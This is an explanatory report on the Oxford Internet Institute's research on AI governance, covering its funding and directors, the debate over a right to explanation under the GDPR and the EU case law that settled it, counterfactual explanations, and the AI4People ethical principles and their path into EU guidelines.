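# The Oxford Internet Institute's research on AI governance and ethics

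## The institute, its directors and its part in UK policy

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) is a department of the University of Oxford that studies how digital technology affects society. The university founded it in 2001 within its Social Sciences Division, and it also teaches master's and doctoral students. Its *About* page describes its field as "the social science of the Internet". Over the past decade, a good deal of its research has shifted to artificial intelligence: whether the law lets people challenge decisions software makes about them, which ethical principles governments should adopt, how technology companies treat their workers, and how people fare when they rely on chatbots.

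A social science department contributes to AI governance mostly by providing people who can answer the non-technical questions. A computer scientist can measure how often a hiring program rejects women, but it takes lawyers and people who study government to work out whether that rate breaks discrimination law, who would have to prove it, and whether any regulator has the power to inspect the program. Oxford University promised "political scientists, lawyers, medics, economists and computing scientists working together" in *e-Research* (2001), the press release that announced the institute. The OII is separate from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which approaches the subject through philosophy, and from the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival until it closed in 2024.

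### A founding gift and a partial match

Derek Wyatt, a Labour MP, came to Oxford in June 2000 with proposals for making the university a centre of internet policy. Andrew Graham, an economist and the acting Master of Balliol College, was among those who heard him. Graham had spent more than two years looking for an internet project to put in a college building. As he recounts in *The Origins of the Oxford Internet Institute*, he and a colleague sent the Vice-Chancellor a plan six days after Wyatt's visit. They wanted an institute that crossed disciplines, was separate from the existing faculties and avoided "capture, especially by donors".

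Dame Stephanie Shirley, a potential donor who had made her money in computing, questioned Graham for nearly four hours that September. At the end of October her foundation agreed to give £10 million, on the condition that Oxford seek roughly the same amount from the government. Ministers liked the idea but had no money for it. When Graham heard that the education department was about to offer £1 million, he asked officials not to send the letter because he expected that no larger offer would follow. In April 2001 the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which distributed public money to universities, approved £5 million over five years. Oxford University announced the institute on 4 May with £15 million in funding.

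The funding council HEFCE gave the Oxford Internet Institute less than Shirley's £10 million, although the institute's *Our History* page describes her gift as "matched" by HEFCE. People in government had assured Graham that a second £5 million would come. By 2006 the education secretary and the head of HEFCE had both changed, the original fund had closed, and the government had withdrawn the only letter that recorded the understanding, because the figures in it were wrong. HEFCE awarded another £1.75 million in 2007, bringing its total to £6.75 million on these figures, and the university added £0.75 million.

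Graham thinks the institute survived the shortfall because Oxford had made it a full department. Unlike an institute inside another department, an Oxford department can admit its own students and take a share of their fees. That status still shapes the Oxford Internet Institute's income, 48% of which came from tuition fees in 2024–25, with 33% from research, 14% from endowments and 5% from other activities. A department with that mix is less exposed to any one sponsor than a centre that relies on grants, though an individual researcher's post may still depend on a single grant.

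### The directors and Whitehall

Graham ran the institute himself until Oxford found a director. The first person offered the job declined it for personal reasons in January 2002. William Dutton, a scholar of communication, took over that July and stayed until 2011. He studied how technology shifts power between people and institutions. At a launch conference in his first months, nearly 300 people from industry, universities and politics discussed how to connect research to policy.

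Helen Margetts, director from 2011 to 2018, had the closest documented ties to UK government. She worked as a computer programmer before becoming a political scientist, and she studies how computers affect the running of the state. Before joining Oxford she co-wrote reports on government's use of the web for the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. In March 2011 she gave expert evidence to the House of Commons committee investigating the cost of public IT projects. From 2018 to 2025 she directed the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and she has sat on the Home Office's scientific advisory council. She is now at the London School of Economics.

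Philip Howard, who succeeded her as director from 2018 to 2021, works on computational propaganda, the use of automated accounts and other software to manipulate public opinion. This work bears more on election policy than on the rules for AI products. In a brochure from the Oxford Internet Institute (2021), he gave his personal mission as increasing civic engagement and solving social problems "through data science".

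Victoria Nash had been at the institute almost from the start. Graham's team hired her in August 2002 as a policy and research officer, its first longer-term academic post. She became director in March 2021, according to *Dr Nash's OII Directorship extended to end 2025* (Nash, 2024), and held the post until December 2025. The institute's influence on online child safety policy is harder to trace. On its fundraising page, the institute says its work "informed guidance on children's digital wellbeing", but it does not name the guidance or the body that issued it.

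Scott A. Hale became director in January 2026, with Kathryn Eccles as his deputy. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (2025), Hale combines computational and social science methods to study misinformation and communication across languages. Eccles studies technology in museums and cultural heritage. Directors now come from the institute's own faculty and usually serve three years, which is too short for any of them to become its permanent representative in London. Individual researchers have tended to do the policy work. By 2019, for instance, the philosopher Luciano Floridi was advising the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, and sitting on the board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

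### Money from technology companies

Oxford's Vice-Chancellor, Colin Lucas, justified the institute in the 2001 press release by pointing to the "huge commercial interests" in the internet and the need for an independent voice. Williams (2019) examined that independence in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, a New Statesman investigation that used freedom of information requests to establish that Oxford as a whole had taken at least £17 million from Google. Much of the money went to technical research, but some, from Google and its sister company DeepMind, supported OII work on the ethics of AI and on automated decisions.

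Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt are the researchers whose names appear most often in the institute's work on AI law. Wachter is a lawyer and professor of technology and regulation. Mittelstadt is a data ethicist who founded the institute's research programme on the governance of emerging technologies, which Wachter now leads. In January 2017 they and Luciano Floridi published an article arguing that EU data law gave people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. Google then funded work on auditing such decisions, and DeepMind later funded a project that Wachter led from January 2018.

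Williams found that two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on algorithmic accountability, published after that project began, did not acknowledge DeepMind's funding. Academics he consulted said that disclosure would have been normal. The institute answered that business supplied only a small proportion of its funding, that external money did not compromise its research, and that the pair had recently written papers that declared DeepMind's support and called for stricter regulation. It refused to reveal the value of the individual Google grants. A university spokesperson said that publications "will always acknowledge the source of any funding" that supported the work. That seems inconsistent with the two papers unless DeepMind's money did not support them.

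There is a decent case that disclosure fell short, but a much weaker one that money changed anybody's conclusions. By Williams's own chronology, the 2017 article, which was the most convenient to a company like Google, came out before the grant. But a grant can steer a researcher towards some questions and away from others without changing the answers, and critical papers don't rule that out. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor whom Williams quotes, argued that a university gives up its central role when it takes a company's money to study practices at the core of that company's business. Google replied that it paid for discrete pieces of research and often disagreed with the results.

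Most of the Oxford Internet Institute's rules on independence come from the university. According to the institute's *Transparency* page, externally funded projects must follow University policies, outside funders occasionally carry out audits, and a steering board of staff has general oversight. The page sets no limit on company money and excludes no company. The list of supporters for 2024–25 includes the publishing and data company RELX, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but none of the large American platforms. That list covers only the 5% of income classed as "other income". Research grants can also come from industry, and readers have to check the separate project pages to find out which ones do.

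In *Personal Reflections on Twenty-Five Years of the Oxford Internet Institute*, Dutton (2026) listed research independence as one of three priorities for the department and doubted that it would be easy to keep. He worried more about the emotional climate around AI and social media than about sponsors.

### Regulating before the effects are clear

The funding did not make Wachter and Mittelstadt friendly to the industry. Both want governments to regulate AI early and to concentrate on harms that people already suffer. They argued for this in May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was leaving Google, had warned about AI and an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others had called for a pause in its development. In *No need to wait for the future*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) responded that AI was already spreading bias and misinformation and consuming large amounts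 of energy and water. They gave the example of a recruitment program that favours men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computing experts are men. They also wrote that the world was not on a path to machines that could surpass human intelligence, and that talk of future catastrophe "diverts attention" from present dangers.

Their prediction about machine intelligence is the weakest part of that comment. Progress since 2023 has been far faster than they allowed for, but the list of present harms doesn't depend on the prediction.

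That October, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Mittelstadt replied that this ignorance was overstated, because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social risks. He also argued that a government that waits for AI's effects to become clear lets companies decide what is possible and appropriate to regulate, and ends up reducing the harms of business models it never questioned. Those business models, he added, might rest on violations of copyright, privacy and data protection law on an unprecedented scale.

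He pointed to discrimination law and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive as proof that legislators can act early. The Directive had rules on automated processing long before modern AI. It is a good example, but he did not mention that a rule written that early has to be broad, and that courts may spend decades working out what it requires. Matthias Holweg of Oxford's business school raised a more practical doubt in the same collection. He thought companies would comply with one global standard, probably the EU's, so it would hardly matter what Britain decided.

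In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It also criticised the fact that developers can pass liability on to the often weaker organisations that use their systems. Mittelstadt had said something similar about leaving the private sector to set the terms, but the similarity alone is not evidence that he influenced the committee.

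The case for putting extreme risks first rests on whether the harm can be undone, and people can accept it while still thinking bias important. A government can compensate the victims of a biased recruitment program and then change the law, but it cannot correct anything after a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity, or after people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Even a modest probability of such an outcome therefore matters a great deal, and since safety research and international agreements take years, the work has to begin before the danger is obvious. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, a comment from elsewhere in Oxford, argued for better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI, which is one part of that work.

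Mittelstadt's answer to Sunak also supports the case for regulating loss of control, because if incomplete understanding is a poor reason to delay rules on discrimination, it is a poor reason to delay these rules too. The remaining disagreement is partly about how likely distant risks are and partly about whether concern for them crowds out concern for present ones. Wachter and Mittelstadt asserted in 2023 that it does, but offered no evidence.

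By October 2026, AI companies were warning of existential risks from their own technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) responded in *AI's existential crisis* that the public, which funds and fuels that technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth.

### Two EU laws and a technical problem

Most of the institute's legal work concerns EU law. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it replaced the 1995 Directive when it began to apply in 2018. It governs what organisations may do with personal data, including limits on automated decisions, which software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, such as an automatic refusal of credit.

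The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is organised around AI systems rather than data. It bans a few uses and sets requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots.

Both laws open with a long preamble of numbered paragraphs, called recitals, followed by the articles, which are legally binding. A recital shows what the legislators had in mind and can help a court interpret an unclear article, but it cannot create a duty by itself. The argument over a right to explanation starts from this difference.

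The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the technical problem the "black box". A programmer who writes the rule "refuse anyone with two missed payments" can quote it to the person refused, but a machine-learning model may contain no such rule. This is because training adjusts many numbers, billions in the largest models, until the outputs fit past examples, and an applicant's score depends on all those numbers together. Its developers can inspect every number and still be unable to tell the applicant why they were refused.

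## Legal analysis: does EU law entitle people to an explanation?

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a "right to explanation". Under such a right, if a computer program turned down someone's loan application, the lender would have to explain why if asked. Officials and journalists soon repeated the claim. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the law guaranteed much less.

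Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi began by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A credit agency can explain how its system works in general, including the kinds of data it considers and what lenders do with the scores. It can also explain one decision by giving the applicant's score, the data behind it and the weight of each item. Before a decision, the agency can usually explain only the system, because there is no result yet. An exception is a simple formula that the agency publishes in full, since applicants can then work out their own scores. After a decision, it can explain both. The public debate was about explaining a particular decision after it was made, and the researchers could not find a right to that kind of explanation in the GDPR.

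### Three places to look for the right

The obvious place to look for a right to an explanation was Article 22, which restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may still make such decisions in some cases, for instance when a contract makes them necessary or the person has consented. They must then let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation. The word appears only in Recital 71, which repeats those safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Wachter and colleagues argued that Article 22 was clear enough to interpret without the recital. They also thought it wrong to fine a company for breaching a duty that legislators had never plainly imposed.

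Their best evidence was the drafting history. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. Parliament wanted to put one in the binding article. The Council, which represents national governments, suggested putting the words in a recital instead, and they were still there when the EU adopted the law in 2016. This seems unlikely to have been an oversight. But it shows only what the negotiators kept out of Article 22, and is little help in interpreting the wording they accepted elsewhere.

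Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". An organisation owes this information when it collects the data, or within a month if the data came from someone else. Normally it has not yet made a decision by then, so the paper concludes that a notice describing the system would be enough.

Article 15 uses the same words but lets people ask at any time, including after a refusal, so the problem of timing disappears. Wachter and colleagues admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter, but they still preferred a narrow reading. They argued that the article covers "envisaged consequences", which seems to refer to the future, that its language differs from Recital 71's, and that most member states had read the equivalent right in the 1995 Directive as covering only how a system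 works in general. These are decent reasons, but the last is weaker than it looks, because they also reported that courts had hardly tested the old right.

They called what remained a "right to be informed". They said courts might one day treat an explanation as one of the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires, but described this as only one possible future. They also warned that the GDPR could prove "toothless" and proposed legislation to strengthen it.

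### The reply from Selbst and Powles

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), thought the debate had focused too much on Article 22. In their view, a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is already a right to explanation, whether or not it is called one. The person who receives the information, who is probably not an engineer, has to be able to understand it and use it to exercise their other rights. For example, someone who suspects discrimination should learn enough to tell whether they have a claim.

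They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the model, together with the applicant's data, would also explain the decision. This is right in principle but of limited practical help, since nobody on either side thought the GDPR required a complete account. Their point about partial accounts is stronger. A lender could list every factor its model considers without giving the weights, which would be information about the system, but they thought it "not much of an explanation".

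They also objected to the 2017 paper's title, which they called "irresponsible". They expected the first company sued under these provisions to cite it, although the paper itself accepted a limited right to learn how systems work. The criticism is harsh, since the paper set out this narrower claim on its first page, but the title was easy to misread.

### Explaining a decision without opening the model

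Whatever the law required, lenders still had the technical problem of explaining models that their own engineers could not explain. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant does not need to understand the model, and the lender can keep its workings secret.

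The paper proposed these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. It urged companies to offer them for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including decisions in which a human had played some part. This would go well beyond what the GDPR required, on the paper's interpretation.

To find a counterfactual, a program leaves the model as it is and alters the person's data. In the first version of the paper, it searches for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

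λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score the person needs. The first part of the sum is a penalty for missing that target. The second part, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the program keeps raising it until the score is close enough to the target. Because a search like this can get stuck on a poor answer, the researchers ran it from several random starting points. The different answers can also serve as alternative explanations.

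The program's answers depend heavily on how it measures distance. The authors trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. For one student with an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3, the network predicted a slightly below-average result. They used the program to find what would have made the prediction average. Its first answer was an exam score of 30.7, a grade average of 3.7 and a race of −0.65. The dataset records race as either 0 or 1, so that last value is meaningless, as is the race of 2.02 that the program gave for another student.

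The impossible values arose because the program treated race as a continuous quantity, like height. The distance measure caused a separate problem because ordinary straight-line distance counts one exam point the same as one point of grade average, even though exam scores vary over a much wider range. The program therefore tended to change grades. By this measure, the absurd answer is only about 0.8 away from the student's real record, whereas raising only the exam score, to 33.0, is 2.5 away. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 removed the impossible values but produced a grade average of 4.4, above the top of the usual American four-point scale. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread, fixed both problems. The program then raised the exam score from 30.5 to 33.0 and left race and grade average unchanged.

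In a second test, on diabetes risk, they measured distance by adding up the separate changes, which favours changing one or two things over changing everything slightly. The resulting explanation was short enough to read out to a patient. One woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her serum insulin level had been 154.3.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

A lender, too, has to choose a distance measure, and its applicants will never see that choice. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identified this as one of several assumptions the method depends on. Another is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do.

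Suppose a lender considers income and time in the current job, and tells an applicant that she needs to earn $5,000 more. If she moves to a better-paid job, her time in the job falls to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she stays and waits for a raise, both figures go up, and she may qualify with less than the extra $5,000. The explanation describes the model accurately but is poor advice. It may also go out of date, because the lender can change its model while she is trying to raise her income.

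Barocas and colleagues compared counterfactuals with the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse. These notices give the main reasons for the refusal, in practice no more than four, and a reason can be as vague as "length of employment". But an applicant who receives only a counterfactual may learn the shortest route to approval and never find out what counted most heavily against her. Since many counterfactuals can be true at once, a lender can also pick the one that suits its own interests.

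A causal model, which represents how a change in one thing affects others, would deal with the job-changing problem. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left one out. They wrote that such models are hard to build and to explain to lay people, and that one important use of counterfactuals is to help people check their records for mistakes. An error in someone's recorded income does not alter their recorded time in a job, so it is sensible to treat the two as independent. This is a good defence where somebody is contesting a decision. But Wachter and colleagues also aimed to help people decide what to do next. The defence does not cover that aim, and on that point Barocas and colleagues have the better argument.

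### The Court of Justice finds a right

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another business draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise an agency could say it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, as Richard de la Tour (2024) pointed out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had considered this point ambiguous. But the Court did not interpret Article 15 in that case, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2024) noted.

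The Court of Justice ruled on this question on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. One Austrian court ruled this inadequate, and another asked the Court of Justice what an adequate answer would contain.

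In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the system worked and of the result. The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles did, that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand, so the information must be good enough to let them contest it. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a formula or describing every step of the calculation, and a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the company thinks the answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

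The central claim of the 2017 paper is therefore wrong about EU law. The question was open when the paper was written, but the law did not change afterwards, because the Court's rulings settle what a law has meant since it took effect. The judges found the right to an explanation in Article 15, where the paper's case had been weakest. They used Recital 71 only to help interpret that article, as the paper had said a recital could be used. One limit that the paper identified also still partly holds, since the right applies only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Since the SCHUFA ruling, those decisions include a score that another business relies on heavily, but not one that a person treats as a minor factor among several.

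The counterfactuals paper did better. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept an explanation of how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual. But the Court did not require one, and it said that people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used. They cannot learn that from a statement that another £15,000 of income would have been enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had themselves written that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved", which Article 15 covers. A company that sends only a counterfactual is therefore taking a legal risk.

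Nothing in the case shows that the judges took the idea from Oxford. They cited no academic work. Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised them before they ruled, listed the 2017 paper in a footnote with eight other publications on the subject, but reached the opposite conclusion to the paper's. He cited Selbst and Powles for the view that information must be useful to the person receiving it. He did not cite the counterfactuals paper or suggest telling people about variations in their data. Counterfactuals were already becoming more popular among lawyers, businesses and computer scientists by 2019, so the judges could have come across the idea in many places or thought of it themselves.

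### A right to reasonable inferences

Even a full explanation may not help someone overturn a bad decision. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that it had marked her down for her address, and she might have no good way to dispute the link between her address and her ability to repay. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that data protection law gives people too little control over what organisations infer about them. They proposed that when an inference is hard to verify and threatens a person's privacy or reputation, the organisation should have to justify using the data for that purpose and show that its methods are statistically reliable. People could also challenge inferences they thought unreasonable. In the Austrian case, the agency would have had to defend the link between its customer's personal details and her ability to pay €10 a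 month. The EU has not adopted such a right.

### The law in late 2026

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system what part the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output, which the GDPR right may not cover if the human did not draw strongly on that output. But it is limited to certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

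It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the delay to the high-risk rules as the most consequential change. The delayed rules are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and for uses such as credit scoring they now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to another firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, which suggests that it already applies. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

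In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate bill to amend the GDPR. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, and would let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Organisations could also refuse Article 15 requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This might lead to disputes over the motives of loan applicants who make requests mainly to help them get the loan. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not include these changes.

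The UK has loosened its rules further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and since February 2026 organisations have been free to make most significant automated decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The UK has kept the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, but its courts do not have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. They may take the judgment into account, but until a UK court rules on the point, a rejected applicant's claim to an explanation is less certain in the UK than in the EU.

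## Ethical principles: Luciano Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab and the EU guidelines

Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on the right to explanation, directed the OII's Digital Ethics Lab, a research group that studied what organisations owe people beyond what the law demands. A lender, for example, can meet every legal duty to explain its decisions and still treat its applicants badly. Floridi and his colleagues wrote about crimes that AI could make easier, cyberwarfare, and how to design AI projects that do some social good. Their clearest influence on policy came from five ethical principles for AI.

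Floridi left Oxford in 2023. His Oxford college announced in *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (Exeter College, 2023) that he would join Yale that autumn as a professor of cognitive science and the new centre's founding director. The college gave no reason for the move beyond the job. The Yale centre works on much the same topics as the Oxford lab and openly aims to influence policy, so his focus doesn't seem to have changed.

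### Forty-seven principles under five headings

The five principles came from AI4People, a project that began at the European Parliament in February 2018. Floridi chaired its scientific committee, though it was not an OII project. Companies, governments and professional bodies were then issuing many ethical statements. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) warned that so many statements could create a "market for principles", where an organisation could choose the ones it liked best.

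In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six existing documents instead of starting a new list of principles. The Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration came from conferences or forums of researchers and others. The IEEE, an engineers' association, wrote a third document. The other three came from a House of Lords committee, an ethics group that advises the European Commission, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies.

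Floridi and Cowls counted 47 principles across these documents. They left out five of Asilomar's 23 because they concerned the practicalities of research, and included only three of the Partnership's eight. Asilomar still supplied 18 of the 47.

The committee then sorted the 47 principles under the four that doctors and medical ethicists commonly use. Beneficence means doing good, which for AI covers human well-being, dignity and the state of the planet. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, including breaches of privacy, misuse and an AI arms race. In medicine, autonomy is a patient's right to decide about treatment. For AI, the committee took it to mean that people choose which decisions to hand to a machine and can take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Justice means sharing the benefits, removing unfair discrimination and protecting arrangements such as social insurance.

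Some demands in the documents, such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility", did not fit under these headings. They responded to a problem that seemed new, in which a small number of people build systems that affect nearly everyone and that few outsiders can understand. The committee's fifth principle, explicability, covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The other four principles depend on it, since nobody can tell whether a system is harmful or unjust without knowing what it does. The committee also recommended that people be able to get a clear explanation of important decisions, whatever the GDPR already required.

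The exercise is good evidence that these organisations had similar concerns, but weaker evidence that they agreed, because the headings are broad enough to cover almost any concern. For example, the committee put privacy under non-maleficence, but control over one's own data could fit equally well under autonomy. Only four of the six documents explicitly mention autonomy. Floridi and Cowls also acknowledged that every document came from a global initiative or a Western democracy.

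### What the principles settle in one case

Suppose a city council uses a program to flag possibly fraudulent benefit claims. Beneficence is a reason to use the program if the money saved pays for other services, while non-maleficence is a reason against it if an honest family loses its rent money during an investigation. Under autonomy, officials must be able to overrule the program or switch it off. Explicability requires the council to tell claimants why it is investigating them and which official is responsible.

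This would rule out letting the program stop payments irreversibly, without a reason and with nobody answerable for the result. But the council would still have to decide how much to reveal, because a full list of what triggers an investigation would help people commit fraud. It would also have to decide whose autonomy matters, since the claimants never chose to hand the decision to a machine.

Justice is even harder to apply. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 claimants, with 100 fraudulent claims in the first and 50 in the second. If the program catches all the fraud but half the people it flags are honest, it flags 200 people in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second. A flag is equally reliable in both places, which is one kind of fairness. However, about 11% of honest claimants in the first neighbourhood face an investigation, compared with about 5% in the second.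 To even out those rates, the council would have to miss some fraud in the first neighbourhood or investigate more honest people in the second. People who sincerely support justice could therefore disagree about what the council should do.

### From AI4People to the AI Act

The European Commission set up its Expert Group in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, including Floridi. On 18 December, three weeks after the AI4People paper came out, the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which contained the paper's five principles in the same order. The group wrote that AI4People had "proposed and justified" them, and it also took the word "explicability" from the paper.

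But Floridi had chaired one committee and sat on the other, so the match does not mean that a second set of experts had reached the same conclusion independently. AI4People was also not the Expert Group's only starting point. According to Nathalie Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group's first theoretical input was the statement by the Commission's ethics advisers, one of the six documents that AI4People had compared. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew the process well but was hardly neutral.

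More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. In the final guidelines of 8 April 2019, the group kept four of the five principles and renamed three of those. Recital 27 of the AI Act refers to the guidelines, but the seven "non-binding ethical principles" it lists are the more practical requirements from their second chapter, not the four principles or the original five. The last column of the table below pairs the seven with the nearest of the original five, which is a matter of judgement.

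| AI4People and the draft, 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 | Nearest items in Recital 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | (none) | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance |
| Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Justice | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
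| Explicability | Explicability | Transparency; accountability |

The Expert Group's December draft had roughly the same principles as AI4People's 2018 report, but its final guidelines have no principle of beneficence. Smuha names beneficence as one of the most disputed points in the group, although she does not explain why the group dropped it. The AI4People Institute, the project's successor, claims on its website that the group "fully adopted" the report, which is false of the final guidelines. Floridi and Cowls's phrase "largely adopted" is more accurate, but their table still marks all five principles as present in the group's guidelines.

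The institute also says it was "at the origin" of the process that led to the AI Act. The dates don't support this very well. The European Commission advertised for members of the Expert Group in March 2018, a month after AI4People began and eight months before it published its principles. The link between the guidelines and the Act is better established. The Commission describes its 2020 White Paper on AI as "largely inspired" by the group's work, and Recital 7 says the Act's rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. AI4People therefore contributed to the Act's background, but indirectly and through the recitals.

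### Medicine without the medical profession

One of the best criticisms of this approach came from Mittelstadt, who worked in Floridi's department and co-wrote the 2017 paper. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles or values for AI. He accepted that these resembled medical ethics, but objected that AI development lacks four things that make medicine's principles work.

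Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, while a company that builds AI owes its fiduciary duty to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings. Medicine has established ways of applying principles to actual cases, such as ethics committees and professional boards. Doctors who break the rules can face legal and professional sanctions, while software engineers generally need no licence that a regulator could take away.

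Mittelstadt called fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts". People can disagree about them in good faith, and a shared list of principles hides the disagreement until someone has to build a system. The council with the fraud program faces this problem. He also worried that companies that sign up to principles give governments a reason not to regulate.

Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, acknowledged a large gap between principles and practice, but thought that people would find it harder to design AI together without a common framework. Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, cited Mittelstadt's criticism and gave a more practical reply, proposing that a company's declared principles be used as the standard for internal audits before it releases a system. Even a vague promise gives an auditor something to hold a company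 to, although a company that writes its own promises can make them easy to keep.

Mittelstadt's claim that principles alone are not enough is hard to dispute, and AI4People never said otherwise. Its 20 recommendations included an EU oversight agency similar to the European Medicines Agency, a way for people to get redress, and codes of conduct for AI professions modelled on those of doctors and lawyers. These would supply some of what Mittelstadt found missing. The AI Act has since added legal accountability, but it does not oblige developers to put the interests of the people their systems affect first, as doctors must do for their patients.

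### Ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the Expert Group, made a harsher accusation. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, published the week the guidelines came out, he accused industry of ethics washing, by which he meant cultivating ethical debate in order to delay regulation. He called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud" and dismissed the phrase "trustworthy AI" as nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy.

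Metzinger's main complaint was about red lines, uses of AI that the guidelines would forbid whatever the benefits. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) reported that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry strongly dominated the guidelines. The final text mentions lethal autonomous weapons and the tracking of individuals as "critical concerns" rather than red lines. Olle Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use.

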